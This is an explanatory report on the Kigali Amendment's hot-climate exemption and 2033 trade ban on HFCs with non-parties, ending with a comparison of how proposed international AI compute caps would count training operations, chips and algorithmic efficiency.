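Group 2's timetable covers every use of HFCs, applies automatically and doesn't affect a country's access to the Multilateral Fund. The exemption covers three types of machine for four years at a time, and a country that uses it gives up some of its money from the Fund. Saudi Arabia could have both, which would give it a later freeze, later cuts and an allowance on top of its limit.

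### What a country gets, and for how long

A listed country that gives notice in time does not need approval, and the decision does not cap the amount it may exempt. Suppose a country has a limit of 900,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and consumes 960,000. If that consumption includes 50 tonnes of R-410A for ducted air conditioners, the country can exempt those 50 tonnes, which equal 104,375 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. That leaves 855,625 tonnes, which is within the limit.

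The country must report the exempted gas separately. The instructions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Reporting on consumption and production under the exemption for high-ambient-temperature parties* require it to enter the tonnes of each gas for each type of machine. The gas must be new and for use within the country, and the instructions cover only bulk gas for servicing. Decision XXVIII/2 does not limit the exemption to servicing, so a country with factories that fill new ducted machines might dispute that restriction.

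Exempted amounts are not eligible for support from the Multilateral Fund for as long as the exemption lasts.

Before the exemption can be renewed, TEAP and a subsidiary body that includes outside experts on hot climates assess whether suitable alternatives exist for each type of equipment. The parties then decide whether to extend the exemption for up to four more years. The table applies the decision's rules to each group's freeze date.

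| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last date for notice | 1 January 2023 | 1 January 2027 |
| Exemption becomes available | 2024 | 2028 |
| First four years end | End of 2027 | End of 2031 |
| TEAP's first assessment | 2028 | 2032 |
| Parties review the need for an extension | By 2029 | By 2033 |
| First cut below the baseline | 2029 | 2032 |

For both groups, the first four years fall entirely within the freeze. The exemption expires before the cuts begin, so it can help a country meet them only if it is renewed. The review may also come too late, because TEAP doesn't have to report until after the first term ends. The parties promised to develop a faster renewal process for cases with no feasible alternative.

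Group 1 countries that have never had the exemption may no longer be able to get it. The decision lets a country give notice every four years "should it wish to extend the exemption", which seems to exclude countries that never had one. If so, Mali, which is on the list and well over its limit, would need a new decision to start using the exemption now.

### Eight notices and eight withdrawals

All eight countries that gave notice are in Group 1, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Notification of intention to use the HAT exemption* (HAT stands for high ambient temperature).

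| Country | Withdrew | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Gambia | July 2024 | Will not use it |
| Benin | August 2024 | Its HFC plan showed no need for it |
| Senegal | September 2024 | Wanted funding for its HFC plan |
| Chad | September 2024 | None |
| Nigeria | October 2024 | Weighed the effect on approval of its HFC plan |
| Egypt | December 2024 | Does not intend to use it |
| Eritrea | August 2025 | Will not use it in its phase-down |
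| Guinea-Bissau | September 2025 | None |

Eritrea and Guinea-Bissau withdrew from the exemption only after 2024, the first year of the freeze, so they could have exempted some gas that year. The Secretariat's list includes the notices but no amounts.

The funding rule seems to have been decisive for Senegal, and probably for Nigeria. During the freeze, most countries did not need the extra room the exemption offered, while the Multilateral Fund offered money for training, equipment and factory conversions. Nigeria's baseline correction of 2025 was also a better remedy than the exemption, because it raised the country's limits for all uses of HFCs without any loss of funding.

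No Group 2 country was on the Secretariat's list in May 2026. According to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*, six of the 34 countries (Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Sudan) have not joined the amendment, so they have no HFC limits to be exempt from.

### The deferral for HCFC-22

The parties linked a second concession to the exemption. Developing countries faced a steep HCFC cut in 2025, and HCFC-22 works well in high heat. If a country operating under the exemption exceeded its HCFC limit because of HCFC-22 for the three types of air conditioner, the compliance committee and the Meeting of the Parties were to defer its case for 2025 and 2026. The country had to request the deferral and keep to the HCFC timetable in its other sectors.

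Hardly any country could have qualified. Six of the eight had withdrawn from the exemption before 2025, and Group 2 countries cannot use it until 2028. A Group 2 government had little reason to claim it earlier, because it could import HFCs without limit in 2025 and 2026, and those imports would raise its HFC baseline. If it had tried, it might have argued that being on the list was enough, because the list's title describes all 34 as "countries operating under the high-ambient-temperature exemption".

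The parties had agreed to consider by 2026 whether to extend the deferral for two years. The Ozone Secretariat did not put the question on the agenda for the November 2026 meeting or mention an extension in its summary of the 22 decisions adopted there. The deferral appears to be ending without a decision.

### A real need, or the price of agreement

The choice of countries suggests that the parties took the engineering seriously. The list includes Chad, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau and Togo, which had little power to hold up a global agreement, and leaves out India, which had a great deal. According to UNEP, TEAP's task force had also been revising its work on high-temperature criteria before the Kigali meeting, in response to governments' comments.

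Nine countries received both the exemption and Group 2's later timetable, which is harder to explain by need. They already had four more years before their freeze and generous baselines, so the exemption adds little for them until the 2030s. It probably served mainly as insurance, letting governments that doubted refrigerant makers' promises accept limits running to 2047. It has done almost no harm to the climate so far.

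The exemption's lack of use doesn't show that the problem has gone away, because no listed country has yet had to go below its baseline. The first useful sign will be whether any Group 2 country gives notice by 1 January 2027. Countries have so little to lose by giving notice that, if none does, they are probably confident they can manage the freeze without the exemption.

If a country uses the exemption, abuse will be hard to spot at the border. Ducted systems and wall units can use the same gas, R-410A, and a technician can fill both from one cylinder. A better check is to compare the exempted amount with the machines in use. If a country has 500,000 eligible machines that hold 4 kilograms each and lose a tenth of their gas every year, it needs about 200 tonnes a year for servicing. A claim for 600 tonnes would suggest that most of the gas was going elsewhere.

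A jump in exempted gas in 2047, when Group 2's steepest cut takes effect, would also look like a way to avoid that cut. So would continued claims for R-410A by a country whose neighbours, in the same heat, were already selling ducted machines that use HFC-32. TEAP's review could detect the second case because it covers the alternatives for each type of equipment. But because exempted amounts have no ceiling, the decision's main weakness is that it does not ask anyone to check whether a particular country's tonnage is plausible.

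### Other exemptions from 2029

Separately from the exemption for hot countries, the parties left room for exemptions for other uses, such as essential or critical ones, and agreed to consider in 2029 how to grant them. For older chemicals, a government nominates a use for a particular year, TEAP assesses it and the parties decide. In Kigali in 2016, for example, they considered nominations for essential uses in 2017 and critical uses in 2017 and 2018.

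Medical inhalers and fire suppression are the most likely candidates for an exemption. The Secretariat lists new inhaler propellants as a challenge and notes that some fire-suppression systems still have no fully viable alternative. Helen Tope, a member of TEAP's task force, told delegates in 2016 that multi-dose dry-powder inhalers cost more than those using HFCs, but that single-dose ones were cheaper and even low-income patients could afford them.

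Inhalers and fire suppression may not need an exemption. They cause only a few per cent of HFC emissions, and the phase-down permanently allows each country to use some HFCs. A government could reserve part of that allowance for them if it moved its air conditioners to other refrigerants in time.

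## Restricting trade with countries that have not joined

A country that stays out of the Kigali Amendment has no HFC limit, so it can import as many HFCs as it likes without an exemption. From 1 January 2033, members are due to be banned from selling HFCs to countries outside the amendment or buying HFCs from them.

### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol has restricted trade with countries that have not joined since 1990, and the Kigali Amendment adds HFCs to that article. According to the treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the HFC additions take effect 14 years after the rest of the amendment. They also needed at least 70 ratifications, and the European Union's ratification doesn't count in addition to those of its member states. The amendment had 176 members in November 2026, far more than required.

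The ban applies to any "State not party to this Protocol". Under paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, a consolidated text that includes every amendment, a state counts as a non-party for a particular substance if it has not accepted the limits in effect for it. Without this definition, the ban would affect almost no country, because nearly all of them belong to the Protocol. Under the definition, Jamaica counts as a party when it buys HCFC-22 but will count as a non-party from 2033 when it buys HFC-32.

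Paragraph 8 lets members trade with an outsider if a Meeting of the Parties finds that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits and with Article 4 itself, and if it has reported the data to prove it. The outsider would have to stay under the HFC limit for its group and refuse to trade HFCs with other outsiders, so it would have most of the obligations of membership without having ratified. The exception is therefore useful mainly to a government that intends to join but has a slow parliament. Such a government would need a decision from the Meeting by late 2032 to avoid an interruption in its supply.

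From 2033, members also may not give new subsidies, aid, export credits or insurance for equipment or technology that would help a non-member produce HFCs. They must discourage exports to non-members of technology for making and using HFCs, but only "to the fullest practicable extent". Neither rule covers technology for recovering or destroying the gases, or for developing substitutes. A chemical company from a member country that wanted to build an HFC plant in a non-member country would have to do so without its government's help, and could not sell the HFCs to any member.

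### Exports that count at home

A country normally subtracts its exports when calculating its consumption, but under Article 3 in UNEP's consolidated text, it has not been able to subtract exports to non-parties since 1 January 1993.

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a and exports 500, of which 100 go to a country that has not joined. It may subtract only the other 400 from its production, so its consumption is 600 tonnes. The 100 tonnes count against its own limit as 143,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, although nobody in the country will use the gas. As the limit tightens, its government has more reason to refuse export licences for such sales.

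It is less clear whether this rule already covers HFC sales to a country like Jamaica. Article 3 is in force now, and only the changes to Article 4 are delayed until 2033. But the substance-by-substance definition of a non-party applies "for the purposes of" Article 4, and Article 3 does not define the term. An exporter could argue that Jamaica is a party because it belongs to the Protocol. Some national laws define "party" more narrowly. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018*, for example, define a "party" for HFCs as a party to the Kigali Amendment.

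### Gas in cylinders and gas in machines

The HFC ban, like the HCFC ban, covers the gases but not products that contain them. For CFCs, Article 4 required the parties to list products containing the gases and then stop importing them from countries that had not joined. The list, in Annex D of the Protocol, includes refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols, fire extinguishers and insulating panels. Article 4 has similar paragraphs for two other sets of older chemicals, but the Kigali Amendment did not add one for HFCs.

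A factory in a non-party could therefore keep selling air conditioners filled with R-410A to members after 2032, if it could get the gas. Trade in the other direction is more likely, with members selling filled machines to non-parties. *Montreal Protocol Parties Agree to Enhanced Anti-Dumping Actions* (Climate and Clean Air Coalition, 2023) describes a separate decision on cooling equipment that exporting countries no longer allow at home. Ghana, which presented the proposal for the African Group, had received nearly 3 million used fridges since 2005. The decision aims to protect importing countries from old machines, whether or not those countries have ratified the amendment.

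The parties also considered banning trade in goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They never adopted a list of such goods. An inspector can find refrigerant in a fridge but cannot tell from a cleaned circuit board which solvent the factory used.

### The 22 countries outside

allAfrica names the 22 parties to the Protocol that had not ratified the amendment in November 2026. The table sorts them by the timetable they would follow if they joined.

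| Timetable | Countries outside | Share of baseline allowed in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Most non-Article 5 parties | Monaco, Ukraine | 30% |
| Later-starting non-Article 5 parties | Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan | 30% |
| Article 5, Group 1 | Afghanistan, Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Dominica, Equatorial Guinea, Guyana, Jamaica, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan, Suriname, Timor-Leste, Yemen | 90% |
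| Article 5, Group 2 | Iran, Iraq, Qatar | 90% |
| Article 5 status undecided | State of Palestine | 30% or 90% |

Members include all the main producers of HFCs and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, over 92 per cent of the world's population. None of the 22 countries that have not joined appears to make a significant amount of HFCs.

Suppose a Group 1 country outside the amendment has no HFC factory and would have a baseline of 100,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. It imports 40 tonnes of R-410A a year, equal to 83,500 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If it joins before 2033, it can keep importing that amount in 2033 and 2034, when its limit would be 90,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In 2035 the limit falls to 70,000 tonnes, enough for 33 tonnes of R-410A or 103 tonnes of HFC-32. If it stays out, its legal imports fall to zero on 1 January 2033.

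A country that has not joined would still be able to import air conditioners that already contain refrigerant, and gases the treaty does not limit, such as propane and HFOs. But it would lose the HFCs that technicians use to top up machines already installed. Technicians can't safely put propane into a machine designed for R-410A, so a hospital or cold store whose system leaked would have to find recovered gas, buy a new system or buy from a smuggler. The ban would therefore do the most harm to existing equipment, which is the hardest for a government to replace quickly.

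The choice is harder for Ukraine. If it joined in time, it would still have to reduce its HFC consumption to 30 per cent of its baseline in 2033 and 20 per cent in 2034. But if it stayed out, the ban would cut off its HFC imports, so even Ukraine has a reason to join.

A country must deposit its ratification by 3 October 2032 to be a member when the ban starts, because the amendment takes effect for each country on the ninetieth day after deposit. Several of the 22 are at war or recovering from one. Iran's representative told the parties in November 2026 that US and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure had delayed its ratification, according to the Tehran Times' *MOP38*. Threatening to cut off refrigerant can do little about such delays.

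### The earlier bans on CFCs and HCFCs

The parties have used trade bans against outsiders twice before on a large scale, and both times they moved much faster.

| | CFCs | HCFCs | HFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties agreed on the ban | 1987 | 1999 | 2016 |
| Import ban starts | 1990 | 2004 (2013 for developing countries) | 2033 |
| Export ban starts | 1993 | 2004 (2013 for developing countries) | 2033 |
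| Covers products containing the gas | Yes, on import | No | No |

The 1987 version of Article 4, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the Protocol taking effect. Its ban on exporting CFCs to non-members began in 1993 and covered only developing-country members. Developed countries could still export to non-members, but those exports counted towards their own consumption. The parties later extended the export ban to all members.

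The 1987 text also made an exception for countries that complied without joining, and the parties soon used it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a 1992 decision that applied the exception to Colombia. It also lists decisions from 1993 and 1994 on states that had not ratified the 1990 London Amendment, which added more chemicals to the treaty.

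Countries disagreed over who counted as a non-party for HCFCs, because two amendments controlled these chemicals. The 1992 Copenhagen Amendment limited consumption, and the 1999 Beijing Amendment limited production and introduced the trade ban. Many countries had ratified the first but not the second. In a 2003 paper circulated by the Ozone Secretariat, Argentina proposed that if such a country produced HCFCs, it should be treated as a non-party when it exported them, but be allowed to import them freely because it had accepted the consumption limits.

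The parties chose a simpler rule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/3*, which required developed countries to ratify both amendments or lose their HCFC trade. Those that were late could keep trading until the end of the 2005 meeting if, by 31 March 2004, they had announced that they would ratify, certified that they were complying and sent data. At that meeting, the parties used the exception in Article 4 to help Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan, which had still not ratified.

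Developing countries had much longer before the trade ban applied to them. They had no HCFC limits until 2016, so the parties agreed that these countries could not yet be treated as non-parties. In 2007 the parties brought the developing countries' HCFC freeze forward to 2013, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/9* moved the trade ban to the same date.

In late 2012, a few weeks before the ban on HCFC trade was due to apply to them, seven developing countries had not ratified the Beijing Amendment but were complying with it. The parties let trade continue with all seven: Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua. All of them had ratified by March 2014. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014), a rule updating the US ban on HCFC trade, lists only four developing countries that had not: Kazakhstan, Libya, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia. (The parties classify Kazakhstan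 as a non-Article 5 country.) The parties had not made an exception for any of the four, so members could not legally sell them HCFCs. Mauritania and Saudi Arabia ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2025, which required them to accept the Beijing Amendment too.

Arguments like those over HCFCs are unlikely to delay the HFC ban. A single amendment limits both the production and the consumption of HFCs, so a country can't accept one limit without the other. By 2033, every group of countries will also have had limits for at least five years, so developing countries won't be able to argue that theirs haven't started. The negotiators may have chosen such a late date for this reason. If India and Saudi Arabia had not joined, an earlier ban could have applied to them before the limits for their group began.

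### Why a ban can tip countries into joining

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, has argued that without a trade ban, each government does best by staying out while others pay to cut, but that with a ban, each does best by joining once enough other countries have joined.

In a simplified example with 100 identical countries, cutting HFCs costs each one $4.1 million a year, and each country's cuts give every country, member or not, a climate benefit of $0.1 million. If all 100 join, each pays $4.1 million and gains $10 million. But a country gets back only $0.1 million from its own cuts, so joining leaves it $4 million worse off, however many others have joined. As a result, no country joins, even though all would be better off if every country did.

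Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that trade between any two countries is worth $0.2 million a year to each of them. A country that stays out loses its trade with every member, while a country that joins loses the $4 million plus its trade with every country still outside.

| Other countries already in | Cost of staying out ($ million) | Cost of joining ($ million) | Better choice |
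|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 4 + 15.8 = 19.8 | Stay out |
| 59 | 11.8 | 4 + 8.0 = 12.0 | Stay out |
| 60 | 12.0 | 4 + 7.8 = 11.8 | Join |
| 90 | 18.0 | 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 | Join |

Once 60 countries have joined, the rest follow one after another. With fewer members, the ban weakens the treaty. If only 20 of the 100 countries had joined, each member would lose $16 million of trade with the other 80, while each outsider would lose only $4 million, so members would want to leave. This is a good reason for the Kigali Amendment to require 70 ratifications before its trade ban takes effect. With that condition, the first countries to join did not risk cutting themselves off from most of the market.

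If a fund paid $2 million of each member's costs, the number of members needed to make joining worthwhile for other countries would fall to 55. But neither a trade ban nor a payment of that size would persuade the first country to join. The first members need another motive, such as a larger stake in the problem or companies that already sell the substitutes.

Countries in the real HFC market differ greatly, which makes the ban stronger. An importer needs access only to the countries that make the gas, all of which are now members. It would lose its whole supply by staying out but gives up almost nothing by joining, because outsiders have little HFC to sell. By the same reasoning, 70 ratifications from countries with no factories would have met the condition but made the ban very weak. Members also lose little by enforcing the ban, which makes the threat believable.

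### Whether trade rules drew countries in

Ulrich Wagner tested the idea that governments' decisions to ratify depend on one another in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016). He modelled a treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. The benefit of joining grows over time and also depends on who else has joined. In the example above, the ban hastens ratification because each new member makes staying out more expensive. Free-riding delays it if governments can benefit from other countries' cuts without joining. Wagner used the dates when countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate which effect was stronger and by how much, and then to simulate ratification under other conditions.

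This is more informative than counting members, since countries might all join over the same few years because substitutes became cheaper. But a trade ban is only one reason why one country's ratification might encourage others to ratify. Governments may also copy their neighbours, or join once their main competitors have accepted the same costs.

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compared 647 environmental treaties and found that those with provisions restricting economic activity tended to gain more amendments and more new members. The proposed explanation is that companies in non-member countries press their governments to join to keep their markets. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster when they had liberalised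 their trade.

Both results fit Barrett's account, but both are correlations. Negotiators may put trade restrictions mainly into treaties that already have wide support, and a government that is opening its economy may be more willing to sign agreements of every kind. The seven countries that ratified the Beijing Amendment around the 2013 deadline are stronger evidence, because the timing matches the date of the ban. But the HCFC freeze began on the same day, so the freeze and preparations for it may also have prompted governments to ratify.

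Funding probably explains more of the early ratifications of the Kigali Amendment than trade restrictions do. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Multilateral Fund spent $18.7 million, an average of about $133,000 per country, to help 141 developing countries ratify the amendment and set up licensing and reporting. A small ozone office can do a lot with that much money. But the grants reached nearly all of the roughly 147 Article 5 parties, so most of the developing countries that have still not ratified must have received one.

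### A ban that starts 14 years late

The most obvious criticism of the ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not joined is that it comes too late to matter. These countries can buy unlimited HFCs for their growing stock of air conditioners for 14 years after the amendment took effect, and a government can wait until October 2032 to join without losing any supply. By November 2026, more than six years before the ban, 176 parties had joined, so most countries evidently did not need it to persuade them.

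The ban on HFC trade with non-parties starts in 2033, but companies make decisions long before then. An air conditioner bought in 2026 may run until 2041, and a country that stays out will have no legal supply of new gas to service it for the last eight years. A company that builds an HFC factory in a non-party in 2027 can sell to members for only six years, probably too short a time to recover its investment. The ban therefore already discourages chemical companies from moving to a country without limits.

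The reply is strongest for factories. Few people who buy an air conditioner know whether their government has ratified the Kigali Amendment or when the trade ban starts. Officials and importers do know, but their government can still avoid the ban by ratifying in 2032. The long delay therefore weakens the pressure on governments more than on chemical producers.

The evidence suggests that the ban had little to do with most of the first 176 ratifications, which the generous early limits and the Fund's money explain better. The ban should affect participation mainly between now and 2032. If it works as Barrett's model predicts, countries with working governments and no war, such as Jamaica, Guyana and Qatar, will ratify before the deadline, and ratifications will cluster in the last two years. If several of these countries are still outside in 2033 and have not asked for the exception, either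 the ban was a weak incentive or they expect members not to enforce it.

### Whether world trade rules allow it

A ban on trade with particular countries appears to conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, generally prohibits import and export bans and requires members to treat each other's goods alike. At least 13 of the 22 countries outside the Kigali Amendment, including Jamaica, Qatar and Ukraine, are WTO members and could bring a case.

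Countries that have joined the amendment would defend the trade ban under Article XX of the GATT, which allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect health or related to conserving natural resources that can run out. The conservation exception also requires a country to restrict its own production or consumption, which the HFC limits do. The ban must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or be disguised protection for domestic industry.

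The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing fleets protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a legitimate conservation aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, demanded that foreign rules closely match their own, and given some exporters three years to adapt but others only four months. In 2001, after the United States had changed its approach, the Appellate Body accepted the ban.

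The HFC ban avoids each of these faults. Every country may join, and the Fund helps poorer ones to do so. A country that has not ratified but has comparable limits can ask for the exception in paragraph 8, so the ban depends on what a country does as well as on whether it has ratified. All countries have had the same notice, more than 16 years, which makes the ban easier to defend but a weaker incentive to join.

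The trade ban's weakest point may be its treatment of products. A country outside the agreement could ask why members refuse to sell it 10 tonnes of R-410A in cylinders but sell it air conditioners containing the same gas. Members could answer that the ban's narrow scope is hardly a reason to condemn it, and that customs officers can check cylinders more easily than millions of machines. The paragraph 8 exception could also cause trouble if members applied it unevenly, such as by granting it to a friendly country with poor data and refusing it to a rival with better data.

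No government has challenged the older CFC and HCFC bans at the WTO. Countries that might have complained could end the ban by ratifying, which cost less than a lawsuit, and nearly all of them did. Other treaties have similar rules, such as the Basel Convention's restrictions on trade in hazardous waste with non-parties. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* urges the negotiators of a plastics treaty to consider banning imports of plastics and their raw materials from countries that stay out. A plastics ban would be much more likely to lead to a WTO case, because a large plastics exporter would lose far more than Jamaica would lose without HFCs.

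## Choosing what an AI limit would count

At the end of November 2026, no binding international limit was in force on AI capabilities or on compute (the calculating work that computers do to train and run AI models). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A more specific understanding, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A French-led declaration, which Canada and Japan have joined, promises early warning of serious AI incidents, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration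 but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes it as voluntary.

The unit of any future AI limit is still undecided. The Kigali negotiators could start from tonnes of gas and weight them by GWP. People who draft AI agreements have suggested counting the operations used to train a model, the speed of a group of computers, the chips that someone holds, or what a finished model can do.

### The thresholds proposed so far

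Most proposals for AI limits count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Large training runs need around 10²⁴ (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) FLOP or more.

Miotti's early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations, regulate those above 10²¹, and have governments meet at least once a year to review these thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps the ban at 10²⁴ but adds limits on chips. The institute wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people.

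*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds of two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) includes a 2023 draft by Tolga Bilge in its review. The figures in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) are examples of possible ceilings rather than firm recommendations.

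| Proposal | Training banned above (operations) | Oversight above (operations) | Limit on groups of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | – |
| Bilge, 2023 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³, and only in a joint international laboratory | – |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ (example) | – | 10²⁰ operations a second (example) |
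| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10¹⁹ operations a second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁰ operations a second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, mainly because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold for that reason. It would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴.

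The European Union's AI Act also uses a number, 10²⁵ operations, but a model above that line faces extra duties rather than a ban.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It would require proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold.

### How the units compare with CO2 equivalents

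CO2 equivalents work well for HFCs because they pass four tests at once. The next table applies the same tests to the AI units.

| Unit | Can officials measure it? | Does it track the harm? | Does it hold steady? | Do unlike items convert into it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 equivalent | Yes, by weight at factories and ports | Closely, if the gas escapes | Yes, to within a few per cent | Yes, by printed GWPs |
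| Training operations | Yes, with access to the site | Loosely | No | Yes, between number formats |
| Computing speed | Yes, from the chips' specifications | Loosely | No | Yes |
| Chips held | Yes, once officials have found them | Loosely | No | Fairly well |
| Tested capability | Only in part | Most directly | Better than compute | Poorly |

Operations need a small conversion rule of their own because computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a 32-bit operation takes more work than a 16-bit one. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, 6 × 10²³ operations at 32 bits count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and break the ban. The same number at 8 bits still counts as 6 × 10²³, so a developer can't halve its total by switching to a less precise format. The 2023 treaty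 draft defined FLOP only as 32-bit operations, which would have left room for disputes about every run in another format.

Chips convert into a common unit almost as easily as refrigerants do. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent. Aguirre's ban on clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second begins at about 101,000 H100s, and the ban in *A Narrow Path* begins at about 10,100.

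Converting chips to H100-equivalents by speed is imperfect, because training also depends on how much data a chip can hold in memory and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Scher and colleagues therefore limit an unmonitored group of chips to 16 H100-equivalents of speed or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, whichever it reaches first. If a chip had half the speed of an H100 but 160 gigabytes of memory, an owner could have 32 of them under the speed limit but only eight under the memory limit. A single conversion factor would miss this difference. HFCs do not have this problem, because a single number, the GWP, covers everything about a gas that matters for the treaty.

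Speed and operations are linked by time:

Training operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A limit on unmonitored chips therefore helps enforce a limit on training operations, because a cheat who stays under the chip limit needs a very long time to exceed the training limit. A cluster running at Aguirre's speed limit would reach his training ban in 116 days, whereas one at the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years.

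None of these conversions measures the resulting model's capability. A tonne of HFC-32 traps the same heat whichever company made it, but the capability a developer gets from 10²⁴ operations depends on its methods and data, which keep improving.

### What five years do to a fixed cap

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 3-fold to 60-fold. The estimates probably differ so much because researchers include different improvements and test different abilities.

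With a fixed cap, the compute a developer can use stays the same but is worth more each year. "Effective compute" expresses this in terms of the methods available when the cap began:

Effective compute = operations allowed × (yearly efficiency gain)^years

The table shows how much a cap would loosen at three rates. The middle rate is illustrative and sits towards the low end of the range. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and leaves runs below 10²² unsupervised. The last column gives the time until a developer under that agreement could match a banned run without telling anyone.

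| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until a banned run needs no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 27 times | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 6 times | 216 times | 7,776 times | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 60 times | 216,000 times | 778 million times | 1.1 |

Even the slowest rate would make a fixed cap ineffective. After five years at that rate, a developer could run 16 H100s for three days and match what 10²⁴ operations achieved at the start. For HFCs, the equivalent would be the true GWP of HFC-134a rising from 1,430 to about 347,000 while governments kept using the old figure. The IPCC's actual revisions would change a country's limit by only 5 or 6 per cent in the R-404A and R-410A examples.

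The highest rate could not last, because after five years of 60-fold annual gains, a single H100 could do in just over a second what had once taken 10²⁴ operations. Progress may still reach that rate in a short burst, though. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If governments had planned for steady progress, one such invention could use up about two years of their safety margin.

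As the compute needed falls, inspectors also have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hidden facilities become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though that figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images.

Governments could try to slow efficiency gains. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods, and Barnett expects that governments would need some such restriction to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. The sharpest difference from the Kigali Amendment is in how new technology affects the limits. When chemists find a better refrigerant, countries can meet their limits more easily and the climate benefits. A better training method lets developers build more capable AI without breaking the limit, which defeats the proposals' aim of limiting what AI can do. A government that wanted only to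 limit the electricity or money spent on AI would welcome the new method.

### Chips last and can be used again

HFC limits count each year's new supply and leave out the gas already in machines. Leaving that gas out does some harm to the climate, but the harm is limited because each tonne can leak only once.

Training a model does not use up an AI chip. One H100 running at full speed performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year, and can do the same the next year. If an AI treaty copied Kigali and limited only new chips, it would take years to have much effect on what a country could train.

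Suppose a country buys 100,000 chips a year and each works for five years, so that it holds a steady 500,000. If a treaty then halves its purchases to 50,000 a year, the country still has 450,000 chips after one year, a fall of only 10 per cent, and takes five years to come down to 250,000. Even a complete ban on purchases would leave it with 400,000 after one year. The newer chips would also be faster than the ones they replaced, so the country's total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, might not fall at all under the halved quota.

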